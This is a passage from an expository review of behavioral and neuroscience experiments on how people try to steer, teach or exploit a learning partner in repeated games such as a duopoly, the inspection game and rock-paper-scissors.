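| **Row: medium** | 40, 52 | 22, 46 | 40, 52 |
| **Row: high** | 35, 40 | 10, 20 | 44, 46 |
| **Row: low** | 40, 52 | 30, 60 | 40, 52 |

The game has three equilibria: both players choose medium, or one chooses high and the other low. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which they choose high. If both choose high, they earn 10 and 20, the worst outcome for each.

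Suppose a column player is sure her partner will choose high. Her best reply is low, which earns 46. If she chooses high anyway, she earns 20, which is 26 less. If that persuades him to back down, she earns 60 a round from then on, 14 more than she would have earned by choosing low. She therefore needs two rounds at 60 to recover the loss from one round at 20.

Before each move, players stated how likely they thought their partner was to choose each of three actions. They received up to 8 points for accuracy, under a formula by which a risk-neutral player earns the most on average by reporting honestly. Terracol and Vaksmann could then compare each move with the best reply to the player's stated belief.

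Terracol and Vaksmann also varied the matching. Forty people kept the same partner throughout, and 36 got a random partner each round. A player could still teach a random partner, but someone else would probably benefit, since the chance of meeting that partner again in the next round was only about 11%. Comparing the two groups shows how much people sacrifice when they have little prospect of a return. They dropped three of the 20 fixed pairs because four people gave nonsensical beliefs or never varied their answers or moves.

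| | Row, fixed partner | Row, strangers | Column, fixed partner | Column, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that weren't the best reply to the player's own belief | 33% | 38% | 43% | 28% |
| Rounds (of 30) choosing high when it wasn't the best reply | 4.7 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Rounds (of 30) avoiding low when it was the best reply | 7.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

The column players behaved as we would expect teachers to. They departed from their best reply (p = 0.013), insisted on high output (p = 0.032) and refused to follow (p = 0.022) more often with a fixed partner than with strangers. None of these three differences was significant for row players.

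Even among strangers, where teaching hardly makes sense, people departed from their best reply in about a third of all moves. Terracol and Vaksmann point out that the departures weren't random, since nearly half were choices of high when low was best, a mistake that greatly lowers a player's payoff. But that share was about the same among strangers as in fixed pairs, and pride, dislike of being pushed around, or optimism could all produce it. Teaching may explain the difference in how often the two groups departed from their best reply, which for column players was 15 percentage points, or four or five moves in a 30-round game.

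### Why only one side taught

Terracol and Vaksmann attribute the contrast between the two roles to incentives. A column player gains 8 points a round by moving from the medium equilibrium to her favourite one, while a row player gains only 4. However, pairs seldom settled on medium output. They mainly contested who would follow, and each side had 14 points to gain from winning. The row player even lost slightly less in a round of fighting, 20 points against 26.

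A better explanation may be that row players didn't need to teach. Their favourite outcome pays the two players nearly equal amounts, 44 and 46, while the column player's favourite pays 30 and 60. Terracol and Vaksmann suggest that a norm of equality made the row player's favourite easier to reach. Among strangers, it accounted for 90% of the equilibria reached in the last ten rounds. A column player who did nothing could expect to end up as the follower, so she had a reason to teach.

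### Did players expect to have an influence?

Terracol and Vaksmann also used the stated beliefs to check whether players thought of their partners as learners. They first worked out what each player would have believed if she had only extrapolated from her partner's past moves, giving less weight to older ones. They estimated how quickly this weight declined separately for each player. Then they tested whether her stated belief departed from this prediction in a way that depended on her own last move.

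In fixed pairs, players' own moves affected what they expected their partners to do next. Relative to what the partner's record implied, players gave the best reply to a move 6 to 11 percentage points more probability when they had just made that move than when they had made a different one. Among strangers, the effect was below one point and not significant. So people expected others to react to their moves only when those others had seen them.

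Row players who had just chosen high expected that choice to have an effect of 14 points, compared with 5 for column players. Column players, who taught more, thus expected less from a single attempt. This makes sense if they knew they would have to persist, but it also shows that believing they have influence isn't enough to make people teach.

### Did partners follow, and did teaching pay?

Of the 17 fixed pairs, six ended up mostly at the row player's favourite equilibrium, six at the column player's and two at medium output, while three never settled. Fixed pairs played the column player's favourite in an average of 6.2 rounds out of 30, compared with 2.8 among strangers (p = 0.039). In the last ten rounds, it made up 44% of the equilibria reached by fixed pairs and 10% of those reached by strangers.

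Column players who persisted more tended to get the outcome they wanted. They had chosen high against their own beliefs in 26% of rounds in the six pairs that settled on their favourite, compared with 12% in the six pairs that settled on the row player's favourite (p = 0.051). Terracol and Vaksmann conclude that tenacious teachers get their way at their partner's expense. The comparison is fragile, with only six pairs on each side, and the causation could partly run the other way. If the row player is stubborn, the column player has no reason to keep trying and will appear in the data as someone who gave up early and lost.

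It is less clear whether column players made money from all this, because Terracol and Vaksmann compare outcomes and not total earnings, but a rough estimate is possible. Column players in fixed pairs had 3.4 more rounds at their favourite equilibrium than those matched with strangers. If each of these replaced a round as follower, they gained about 48 points. They also chose high output in 2.6 more rounds when it was not the best response to their own beliefs. Each such choice had an expected loss of at most 26 points, for a total of at most 69. The true loss was probably lower, since players were rarely certain of what their partner would do. The winners surely did well, but column players as a group may have roughly broken even.

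### How far the fitted model can be trusted

Terracol and Vaksmann also fitted a model of their own, in which a player values an action for its expected payoff now, for a future gain from influencing the partner, and for an intrinsic appeal unrelated to money. They write the future gain in round t of a T-round game as

g (1 − β<sup>T−t</sup>) / (1 − β),

where g is the gain expected in the next round and β is the share of it that survives from one round to the next.

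Terracol and Vaksmann estimate that column players who chose high instead of medium had an expected gain of 3.5 points in the next round with a fixed partner, and 0.6 among strangers. The relative difference is smaller over the whole game, because the estimates of β also differ (0.56 with a fixed partner and 0.86 among strangers). With both estimates in the formula, the total expected gain at the start of the game is about 7.9 points with a fixed partner and 4.5 among strangers. There is almost nobody to teach among strangers, yet the estimated gain is more than half as large, so the model is probably measuring something besides teaching. Terracol and Vaksmann suggest that people may have been trying to teach the whole group of strangers, which is possible, though an individual would gain little from it.

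The future gain is hard to separate from an action's intrinsic appeal partly because of the formula itself. With β at 0.56, the future gain stays above 80% of its full size until three rounds before the end, so both are nearly constant for most of the game. The main evidence for telling them apart is how play changes in the last few rounds and how people who respond strongly to payoffs differ from people who don't.

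Changes in play over time give only weak evidence of teaching. Choosing high against one's beliefs became rarer in both groups, and the drop was steeper in fixed pairs (p = 0.082), as expected if people stop teaching when little time is left to benefit from it. But among column players, who did most of the teaching, the drop didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.448).

So the objection to fitted models has some merit here, and comparing moves with stated beliefs gives better evidence because it needs no estimate of future gains. But asking people before every move what their partner will do may make them think about that partner more than they otherwise would. Terracol and Vaksmann cite an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox in which asking people about their beliefs in an intrusive way changed how they played. Strangers answered the same questions, so the questions can't easily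 explain the difference between the groups, but teaching may be less common when nobody asks them.

Teaching may also depend on the game being simple. A player has to find the leader's output among only three options in the simplified game, compared with about a hundred in the full duopoly. Terracol and Vaksmann report that Dürsch and colleagues found adaptive learning and no teaching in earlier data on people playing the duopoly against each other. They also mention an experiment by Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram on a public good that a group receives only if enough members contribute. People's beliefs about others in that experiment took no account of their own influence, although the experimenters acknowledged that the game was complicated.

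### Teaching that helps the partner as well

In the Paris game, the two equilibria that players fight over each give a total of 90 points, so whatever a successful teacher gains, her partner loses. Both lose while they fight, because two high outputs earn only 30 points between them. Teaching can also help two people find an equilibrium they would otherwise reach slowly or not at all. Schipper treats this as a separate kind of teaching because it speeds up learning, whereas the first kind moves play away from where ordinary learning would lead.

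His example of the helpful kind is an experiment by Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence*. They found that some players acted as teachers, trying to influence their opponents' beliefs and lead the way to a better outcome. Pairs seemed to reach equilibrium more easily when a teacher was present.

Terracol and Vaksmann describe how an earlier draft of that study identified the teachers. The games had a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Some players settled on their equilibrium action before they expected the opponent to settle on his. That action wasn't yet the best reply to what they expected him to do, so they were apparently accepting a loss to lead him to the equilibrium. In each pair, the draft classed the player who settled first as the teacher and the other as the learner.

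The gap between actions and beliefs is good evidence of a sacrifice. The order in which players settled is weaker evidence, because someone who works out the equilibrium sooner will also settle first. The experimenters also did not decide who would be a teacher, so pairs with a teacher may have differed in other ways, such as having quicker players on both sides.

Still, this kind of teaching is easier. Once the partner sees which outcome the teacher is aiming for, following her is in his interest, and he doesn't prefer a different one. In the Paris game, partners did prefer a different outcome, and the teachers had to hold out against them.

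### Do people extort each other?

Extortion is the most one-sided form of teaching. An extorter plays so that the partner's best reply raises the extorter's payoff more than the partner's own. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that such strategies exist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and require memory of only the previous round.

Take the usual payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when one player defects on a cooperator. Suppose the extorter cooperates with these probabilities:

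- 11/13 if both cooperated in the last round
- 1/2 if she cooperated and he defected
- 7/26 if she defected and he cooperated
- 0 if both defected

Whatever he does, her long-run average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as his. If he always defects, both average 1. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and he averages 1.91 while she averages 3.73. A partner who learns from his payoffs will drift towards full cooperation, because every step in that direction raises his payoff a little. She only needs to know that he moves towards higher payoffs, not how he learns. If the factor is one instead of three, both players' payoffs exceed 1 by the same amount. Tit-for-tat has this property, and Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) note in *Direct reciprocity among humans* that it enforces a fair outcome whatever the opponent does.

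An extorter's partner can refuse to cooperate, losing only 0.91 a round while the extorter loses 2.73. Someone who minds being exploited may think that worthwhile, and two equals who both try to extort each other get stuck at mutual defection. Researchers have tested how people respond to programs that extort them, but a human extorter needs some reason to think that her partner will put up with it.

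Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) supplied such a reason in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*. People played a repeated social dilemma in groups, and one randomly chosen member could replace one of the others after every ten rounds. Cooperation generally rose. However, almost half of the people with this power became extorters, who got the others to cooperate while cooperating less themselves. They earned substantially more than powerful players who didn't extort.

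This shows that ordinary people can profit from an extortionate pattern of play when they have an advantage over the other players. It is less clear that they were shaping anyone's learning. A group member who fears losing his place has a reason to cooperate regardless of what he has learned from the extorter's moves. A player who defects as often as she can get away with would also produce a similar pattern without planning to, since defecting always pays more in the current round.

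### Is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma a form of shaping?

People cooperate a good deal in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The strategies they use give some clues about whether this is shaping or plain reciprocity.

Rossetti and Hilbe report that when players know how many rounds there will be, and there are more than a few, cooperation holds up until three or four rounds before the end and then drops. The pattern persists even when players are experienced. In one online experiment, people played ten-round games with changing partners over 20 days, and cooperation within each game still stayed high until round eight. Many players cooperate until a certain round, or until their partner defects if that happens sooner, and then defect for the rest of the game.

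Someone who only reciprocates would keep cooperating to the end with a partner who has always cooperated, so the late drop suggests that much of the earlier cooperation was meant to keep the partner cooperating. This explanation also fits the findings that people cooperate more when another round is more likely and when they hear that some of their opponents may be computers playing tit-for-tat.

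But a player can give up a gain now to influence her partner's next move without teaching him anything. If he plays tit-for-tat, his rule never changes, and she only has to anticipate how he will respond. Teaching would mean getting a partner who doesn't yet cooperate to start, which requires her to cooperate at a loss while he defects.

The strategies that best describe how people play aren't well suited to teaching. In games without a known last round, Rossetti and Hilbe find that most people seem to play tit-for-tat or a variant of it, always defect, or follow "grim trigger", cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting forever. Grim trigger is an effective threat, but once the partner has defected, it gives him no reason to cooperate again. Tit-for-tat rewards him for returning to cooperation, but he has to cooperate first. More lenient players, who respond only to repeated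 defections, come closer to teaching. They are more common when the experimenter adds errors that occasionally reverse a player's choice. But these players say they gave the other person the benefit of the doubt, which is a judgement about what he meant rather than an attempt to change how he plays.

These labels are also uncertain. If two people cooperate in every round, their moves fit grim trigger, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation equally well. Researchers can instead have participants choose a complete strategy in advance, but this reveals only strategies that are on a menu or that depend only on the last round. Neither kind of data shows whether a player who answers defection with defection wants to influence her partner or thinks that defectors deserve it.

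Some evidence suggests that people don't reliably lead each other to cooperate even when both would gain. With the payoffs above and a partner who plays grim trigger, cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. If the chance is at least 0.6, cooperating is also "risk dominant", the better choice for someone who thinks her partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports experiments in which cooperation did not always rise with experience, even when both conditions were met. However, people in such experiments usually get a new partner after each game, so by the time a player gets a defector to cooperate, she may have only a few rounds left to benefit.

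## How far do people track their own influence on a partner?

A teacher needs to predict how her own move will change her partner's next one. In the Paris experiment, players with a fixed partner expected him to react to what they had just done, but Terracol and Vaksmann could learn this only by asking them before every round. Neuroscientists have looked for the same expectation in people's choices and brain scans by comparing learning rules that differ in what a player learns from each round.

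### Three rules for learning from a round

Hampton (2007), in *Model-Based Decision Making in the Human Brain*, compared three such rules in a study with Peter Bossaerts and John O'Doherty. Pairs of people played the inspection game, in which an employee works or shirks and an employer decides whether to inspect. These are the payoffs in cents, with the employer's first:

| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
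|---|---|---|
| **Employer does not inspect** | 100, 0 | 0, 50 |
| **Employer inspects** | 0, 50 | 25, 0 |

Only one player earns anything in each round, so each wants to predict the other and stay unpredictable. At the Nash equilibrium, the employee works a fifth of the time and the employer inspects half the time. The employer then earns 20 cents a round on average and the employee 25. A teacher could earn much more by committing to inspect or work slightly more often than this. If the employer did so, the employee's best reply would be to always work, and she would earn almost 50 cents a round. If the employee did so, he could earn almost 40.

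Take the employer's side. Under reinforcement learning, she only keeps track of how well her own actions have paid. If she chose action a and earned R, she updates its value V<sub>a</sub>:

V<sub>a</sub> ← V<sub>a</sub> + η(R − V<sub>a</sub>).

The learning rate η determines how much one round counts. The employee does not appear in this rule at all.

Under fictitious play, she estimates the chance p that he will work:

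p ← p + η(P − p),

where P is 1 if he worked and 0 if he shirked. She then makes the best reply to her estimate, with some randomness. This version gives more weight to recent rounds, whereas the fictitious-play program in the duopoly weighted them all equally.

The influence model adds a correction for what she has just done herself:

p ← p + η<sub>1</sub>(P − p) − 4η<sub>2</sub>β p(1 − p)(Q − q).

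Q is 1 if she did not inspect and 0 if she did. Her guess at the probability he gave to her not inspecting is q, and β measures how closely players follow their payoffs. If he expected to get away with shirking and she inspected, Q − q is negative, so the last term raises p, meaning she expects the inspection to make him more likely to work.

She can't see q, but she can work backwards from p. Someone who works with probability p must have thought the chance of no inspection was

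q = 1/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 4β,

with payoffs measured in units of 25 cents.

### One round, worked through

Suppose the employer thinks there is a 25% chance that the employee will work. Not inspecting would then earn her 25 cents on average, and inspecting would earn her 18.75. Choices are partly random, and this time she inspects anyway and catches him shirking. Let β be 1, η<sub>2</sub> be 0.2 and the other learning rates be 0.3.

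Reinforcement learning raises the value of inspecting by 0.3 × (25 − 18.75), or about 1.9 cents. Fictitious play lowers p from 0.25 to 0.175 because he shirked. In the influence model, q is 0.775, meaning he was fairly confident that she wouldn't inspect. The model adds a correction of 4 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.775 = 0.116 to the fictitious-play value, which brings p to 0.291.

| Rule | Chance that he works | Value of not inspecting | Value of inspecting |
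|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 0.25 | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | not tracked | 25.0 | 20.6 |
| Fictitious play | 0.175 | 17.5 | 20.6 |
| Influence model | 0.291 | 29.1 | 17.7 |

Catching a shirker makes another inspection more attractive to the inspector under the first two rules, but less attractive under the influence model, because there she expects him to have learned from being caught.

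An influence player uses her effect on her partner only to predict his next move better, and then makes the best reply to that prediction. A shaper would inspect in order to make him work, even at a cost to herself. Hampton acknowledges this limit and leaves open how players could use knowledge of their influence to earn more later, for example by teaching. So a good fit for the influence model would show that people track their own influence, which is one of the things a shaper must do.

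### Does the influence model describe people?

Hampton recruited 16 pairs and scanned one member of each while they played. He dropped one pair for colluding, leaving choice data from 30 people and scans from 15. After a training session, everyone played both roles.

The influence model fitted people's choices significantly better than either of the other rules (p < 0.005). It has an extra parameter, so Hampton also fitted each rule to a player's first 70 rounds and used it to predict the last 30. The influence model again predicted best, but by a tiny margin. It assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of 51.0% to the choices people made, compared with 50.4% for fictitious play, 50.3% for reinforcement learning and 50% for a coin toss. Accurate prediction is hard in a game where both players are trying to be unpredictable, but the model still explains very little of what people did.

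The brain scans were also consistent with the influence model. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, tracked the influence model's predicted rewards more closely than those of reinforcement learning. Activity in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, tracked the size of the correction for the player's own move. The influence signal in the medial prefrontal cortex was stronger in people whose choices fitted the influence model better than they fitted fictitious play.

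A simpler explanation for the behaviour is that players alternate because they think a random sequence should switch often. In both roles, the influence correction pushes a player towards changing her move. An employer who has just inspected expects more work and so stops inspecting, while an employee who has just worked expects fewer inspections and so shirks. A player who alternated without thinking about her opponent would therefore also fit the influence model better than the other two. The stated beliefs in the Paris experiment don't have this problem, because the experimenters didn't have to infer them from moves.

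### Later tests of the model

The largest of the later tests with the inspection game has the same weakness. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) had 122 people play 150 rounds as the employee. Everyone believed the employer was another person, but it was a program that followed the influence model, with settings taken from average human play. The experimenters simplified the correction to κ times the difference between what the player did and what the employer expected, so κ measures how much a player allows for her own influence.

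The influence model again fitted best, but only narrowly. On a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it averaged 306.3, compared with 307.4 for reinforcement learning and 308.4 for fictitious play. People with a higher κ earned more (r = 0.52), but this may reflect a habit of alternating rather than a benefit from tracking one's influence. Hsieh and colleagues treat alternating as the mark of influence play, so a habitual alternator would get a high κ, and she would probably also earn more against this program.

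Of the 122 people, 33 had damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, 16 had damage elsewhere in the brain and 73 had none. The three groups had similar values of κ and earned similar amounts, although the people with medial prefrontal damage took longer to decide. On a questionnaire afterwards, this group also reported trying to influence the opponent's choices. So the medial prefrontal cortex, which was active in Hampton's scans, doesn't seem to be necessary for this kind of play.

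Hill and colleagues had earlier used magnetic stimulation to disrupt another region, the right temporoparietal junction, which lies above and behind the ear. In *A causal account of the brain network computations underlying strategic social behavior* (2017), they report that this weakened the signs, in both behaviour and brain activity, that people were estimating their effect on an opponent. This is stronger evidence than a scan because the experimenters caused the change, but it doesn't show how well people normally make such estimates.

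### When the partner may be a friend or a rival

In the inspection game, players know that their interests conflict. In other settings, people often don't know whether their interests conflict, and a player who guesses wrong will also misjudge the direction of her influence. Suppose she wins by choosing the same card as her partner. If he also wants to match, choosing red makes him more likely to choose red next time, so she should stay with red. If he wants to avoid matching, it makes him more likely to choose black, so she should switch.

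Philippe, Janet and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others*, had 31 people play a card-matching game against a program that they took for another person. The program recorded what each player tended to do after similar recent rounds. In some blocks it used this record to match the player's card and in others to avoid it, and nobody told the players when it changed.

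The experimenters compared about ten models of how people coped. The best one runs two copies of the influence rule at once, one for a cooperative partner and one for a competitive one, and gives more weight to whichever makes the more confident prediction. It did better than either copy alone, reinforcement learning, and the rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss.

This partly answers the objection about alternating, because the cooperative copy pushes players to repeat their moves, and a fixed habit of switching can't produce both patterns. But the effect of reading the partner's intentions was modest. Philippe and colleagues found that people were about 5 percentage points more likely to stay with a card if the program had just behaved like a cooperative partner, and about 16 points more likely if they had just won, so repeating what worked had about three times the effect.

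### Pushing up a partner's offers

The experiments so far show that people have some sense of their own influence. Na, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use that influence to get a better deal, in *Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability*.

In each round, a partner offered the participant a share of $20. If she accepted, they split the money as proposed, and if she rejected the offer, both got nothing. She supposedly faced a new partner every round, with all the partners in a block belonging to the same team, but a program made the offers.

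One team adjusted its offers to the participant's choices, starting at $5. Whenever she rejected an offer, the next one rose by $0, $1 or $2, with equal chances, and whenever she accepted, the next one fell by $0, $1 or $2. Offers stayed between $1 and $9. The other team's offers varied at random around $5, whatever she did. Participants played both teams, and nobody told them that either would respond to their choices.

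The laboratory sample of 48 people played 40 rounds with each team while in a brain scanner, and the online sample of 1,342 people played 30.

| | Laboratory, responsive team | Laboratory, random team | Online, responsive team | Online, random team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $5.90 | $4.80 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| Rejected offers of $1–3 | 77% | 87% | 66% | 86% |
| Rejected offers of $4–6 | 66% | 45% | 67% | 59% |
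| Rejected offers of $7–9 | 28% | 8% | 47% | 15% |
| Self-rated control (0–100) | 66 | 44 | 58 | 26 |

The responsive team's higher offers are only limited evidence that people track their own influence. Someone who rejects every offer below $6 as unfair and accepts the rest will raise that team's offers to around $5.50, even if she doesn't know that her answers affect them.

The rejections of good offers are more informative, because turning down $7 or more is an obvious sacrifice. People in the laboratory did so in 28% of cases when the team could respond, compared with 8% when it couldn't. The duopoly experiment lacked this comparison with an unresponsive partner. Another possible explanation is that people who had seen high offers came to expect them and so became fussier. Na and colleagues allowed for this by including a changing expectation of a normal offer in all their models. A model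 with only this expectation fitted people's choices worse than models in which people also looked ahead.

(The low offers are harder to interpret. Only people who had accepted a lot saw offers of $1 to $3 from the responsive team, so it isn't surprising that this group rejected fewer of them.)

Rejecting offers seems to have earned people more money overall. Someone who accepted every offer would soon drive the responsive team's offers down to $1, and would average somewhat more than $1 a round over 40 rounds. People in the laboratory accepted about half the offers, and more of the high ones than the low ones, so they probably earned around $3 a round.

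People could have done better by accepting only offers of $8 and $9, the most profitable rule in a long game. That rule earns about $4.17 a round and keeps the average offer at $7.50. People raised the average from the opening $5 to $5.90, a little over a third of the way to that level. This fraction slightly understates their success, because even a perfect player needs a few rounds to push the offers up. Many people seem to have started accepting too soon.

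### How far ahead did they look?

In the model that Na and colleagues chose, a player considers the current offer and the two after it. She believes that each rejection raises the next offer by δ dollars and each acceptance lowers it by δ. She counts the next offer at 80% of its value and the one after at 64%.

If she rejects now instead of accepting, both later offers will be 2δ higher. That increase is worth 2δ × (0.8 + 0.64), or 2.88δ, to her now. If δ is $1, the increase is worth $2.88, so on money alone she should accept an offer of $5. If δ is $2, it is worth $5.76, so she should reject the same offer. In the full model she also dislikes offers below what she has come to expect, so she rejects more than she would on money alone.

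A model of players who look two steps ahead predicted 83.7% of the choices made with the responsive team, compared with 78.4% for one step. Three or four steps gave almost exactly the same accuracy as two. In the model, later offers count for less and less, so a player who plans four rounds ahead makes nearly the same choices as one who plans two, and these results can't rule out that people look further than two steps. Still, two steps is a much shorter horizon than that of the teachers in Camerer and colleagues' model, who compare plans for the rest of the game.

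### Seeing influence where there was none

The true average effect of each response was $1 with the responsive team and $0 with the random team. The model's estimates of δ for the responsive team were $1.33 in the laboratory and $1.34 online, and for the random team they were $0.98 and $0.90. So people played as if they had somewhat more influence over the responsive team than they did, and nearly a dollar's worth of influence over the random team, which did not respond to them.

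Some of the second figure may be an artifact of the model, which can explain a rejection only as dislike or foresight. But people's own ratings also suggest an illusion of control. Laboratory participants rated their control over the random team at 44 out of 100, while online participants gave a more realistic rating of 26.

People with higher values of δ also received higher offers from the responsive team, with a correlation of 0.78 in the laboratory and 0.50 online. Na and colleagues take this as a sign that foresight helps. However, when the model's estimate of δ is high, it is largely because the person rejected offers often, which also raises the offers automatically. δ and offers would therefore be correlated even if some people were rejecting offers out of pride.

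Another 27 people played the same game knowing that their opponent was a computer. They behaved much like the others, and their estimated influence was again higher when the offers responded to them ($1.31 versus $0.75). But they rated their control over the two opponents similarly (63 and 57, a difference well within chance). Apparently people can act on influence they can't report. Their similar behavior against a computer also suggests that the skill isn't specific to dealing with other people.

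### How simple the partner was

This is among the strongest evidence that people can steer a responsive partner. Participants gave up money, which caused the offers to rise, and they probably came out ahead. They made fewer such sacrifices when the partner couldn't respond. The result also held in a sample of more than a thousand.

But it would be hard to design a partner easier to steer. The program based each new offer only on the current offer and the participant's last answer. The offer always moved in the same direction or stayed put, and the participant saw the result in the next round. The program had no payoffs and did not detect that she was steering it. A person making offers might hold firm, or get annoyed and offer less. The best-responder in the duopoly was already harder to steer, because a player had to work out how much to produce as well as which direction to push.

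The online sample also leaves out some people who may have failed completely. Na and colleagues excluded 143 participants, about a tenth of those with usable data, because they had accepted every offer or rejected every offer from at least one of the teams. Many were probably clicking through without paying attention, but accepting every offer from the responsive team is also what we would expect from a player who had no idea of her influence.

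### Finding out who controls an outcome

Participants in the offers game could learn about their influence by comparing each offer with the previous one. This is much harder when someone else's actions also affect the result.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting*, had 103 people make choices alongside what they believed was another participant but was actually a learning program. Only one of the two affected the result at any time, and control switched between them every 20 to 30 rounds. When asked who was in control, people were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They sensibly considered the other player's record as well as their own. They were also more likely to think they were in control after a win than after a loss, even though a win was weak evidence of who had caused it.

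This bias matters for teaching because a teacher whose partner happens to do what she wanted may take credit and keep using a method that doesn't work. Kim and colleagues found that people with a stronger bias after wins more often claimed control when the other player had it.

A better way to find out is to run an experiment on the situation. Spiering, Trier and colleagues (2025), in *Active disambiguation guides inferring controllability and cause in social interactions*, found that people do this by playing badly on purpose. Their 67 participants, 31 in a scanner and 36 online, played simple games of skill alongside a fictitious partner and saw one combined score:

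score = c × own performance + (1 − c) × partner's performance,

where c is the participant's share of control. In one phase, participants knew how well they themselves played but had to work out both c and how good the partner was.

Suppose a participant normally performs at 80 and sees a score of 56. Many combinations of control and partner would produce this. If she deliberately performs at 0 in the next round and the score drops to 24, her own play must have contributed 32 points. Since 32 is 40% of 80, c is 0.4, and the partner must be performing at 40. (This assumes that he plays equally well in both rounds.)

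People used this trick more when they were uncertain, and it improved their judgements about who was responsible for the score. So they can see the value of a move that looks foolish in the short run, as a teacher must. But their bonus depended on the accuracy of their judgements, so a bad round cost them less than it would cost a player paid by score. Spiering and colleagues were also studying control over a shared result, and the partner didn't change his play in response to the participant's. People may be less willing to probe a partner when each probe costs money and may also teach him something they don't want him to learn.

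### How deep does a teacher have to think?

Researchers often describe strategic thinking by how many steps of "I think that you think" a player uses. A level-0 player in these games only tracks what the other player does, as in fictitious play. A level-1 player assumes the other player tracks her in this way but doesn't expect him to reason about her in return. A level-2 player thinks the other player may be level-1, and so on.

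One step is enough for most of the teaching described so far. The leader in the duopoly only has to see that the best-responder reacts to her last output, and a participant in the offers game only has to see that rejections raise the offers. More steps help when the other player is also trying to steer. An employee who understands that the employer is inspecting to make him work may wait for her to give up inspecting.

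People differ considerably in how many steps they use. Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, fitted a model to 195 pairs playing an exchange game over many rounds and sorted the players into low, medium and high depth. The same person's depth can also change. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* reports that most participants could adapt their strategies as their opponents became more or less sophisticated, though individuals again differed widely. So a player who uses one step in a particular game may be capable of more, but may have no reason to think harder about an opponent who doesn't seem to be thinking about her.

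The offers game provides little evidence that higher stakes would make people better at steering. Laboratory participants received the full amount of a randomly drawn outcome, while online participants received a tenth, so they had less than a dollar at stake. Yet both groups pushed the responsive team's offers to about $6. The groups also differed in other ways, and the task required only one step of reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether higher stakes would make people think more deeply in harder games.

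Practice within the game also seems to have made little difference after the first few rounds. Na and colleagues note that people's behaviour typically settled after about five rounds. That was long enough to learn that rejecting offers worked, but many people kept accepting offers that were too low. In the duopoly, where the best strategy was harder to find, people who came back for further games did improve.

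## Can people outwit an opponent that is learning about them?

The program in the offers game adjusted to the participants but was not competing with them. An adaptive opponent, which tracks a player's behaviour and adjusts to it, can use what it learns to beat her. But it predicts her next move from her past moves, so if she knows what it will predict, she can build up a pattern and then break it. Beating an opponent this way is called counter-exploitation.

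### Leading a program that counts

In rock-paper-scissors, a player shifts up if her new move beats her last one (rock to paper, for example), shifts down if it loses to her last one, and stays if she repeats it. Suppose a program counts how often she has done each, predicts that she will do the most frequent one next, and plays the move that would beat her predicted move. It breaks ties at random.

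If her last move was rock and the program predicts a shift up to paper, it plays scissors, so she wins by staying with rock. If it predicts that she will stay, she wins by shifting down, and if it predicts a shift down, she wins by shifting up.

Suppose she opens with rock and then paper, so the program has counted one shift up.

| Round | Counts so far (up, stay, down) | Program predicts | Program plays | She plays | Result |
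|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | up | rock | paper (stay) | win |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0 | up or stay | rock or scissors | paper (stay) | win or loss |
| 5 | 1, 2, 0 | stay | scissors | rock (down) | win |
| 6 | 1, 2, 1 | stay | paper | scissors (down) | win |
| 7 | 1, 2, 2 | stay or down | rock or scissors | paper (down) | win or loss |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3 | down | paper | scissors (up) | win |
| 9 | 2, 2, 3 | down | scissors | rock (up) | win |
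| 10 | 3, 2, 3 | up or down | scissors or rock | paper (up) | win or loss |

From round 5 she shifts down three times, then up three times, then stays three times, and so on. The first two moves in each set of three are certain to win. The third is an even gamble, but it makes that shift the most frequent one, so the program predicts it again and she switches to the next shift.

Playing paper in round 7 is a small sacrifice. The program is equally likely to play rock or scissors, so rock would tie or win, while paper could lose. She plays paper because it makes her next two wins certain. Over 300 rounds, she would finish about 200 wins ahead. A player who also knew the program's rule, but always made the best reply for the current round, would finish only about 150 ahead, because the counts would keep returning to a three-way tie, where the player can't predict the program's move.

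The player gains by switching actions before the program adjusts. The program responds to counts of her past actions, and these take time to reflect a change. Committing to one action, as Schipper's teachers do, gains nothing in a zero-sum game like this one.

### Eight programs that learn

Brockbank and Vul (2021) tested whether people can outwit an opponent that is learning about them in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*. They had 194 students each play 300 rounds against one of eight programs, and kept the data from 192 of them. Every program predicted the student's most likely move and played the move that beats it. The programs differed in which patterns they looked for, and therefore in how many counts they kept.

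| What the program tracked | Counts | Students | Who won on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts from the student's own last move | 3 | 21 | Students (p = 0.03) |
| Shifts from the program's last move | 3 | 26 | Students (p < 0.01) |
| Moves after each of the student's own moves | 9 | 24 | Neither (p = 0.12) |
| Moves after each of the program's moves | 9 | 28 | Students (p < 0.01) |
| Shifts after a win, a tie or a loss | 9 | 22 | Neither (p = 0.95) |
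| Moves after each combination of both players' last moves | 27 | 25 | Program (p = 0.02) |
| Moves after the student's own last two moves | 27 | 20 | Program (p < 0.001) |
| Shifts after each combination of last shift and result | 27 | 26 | Program (p < 0.001) |

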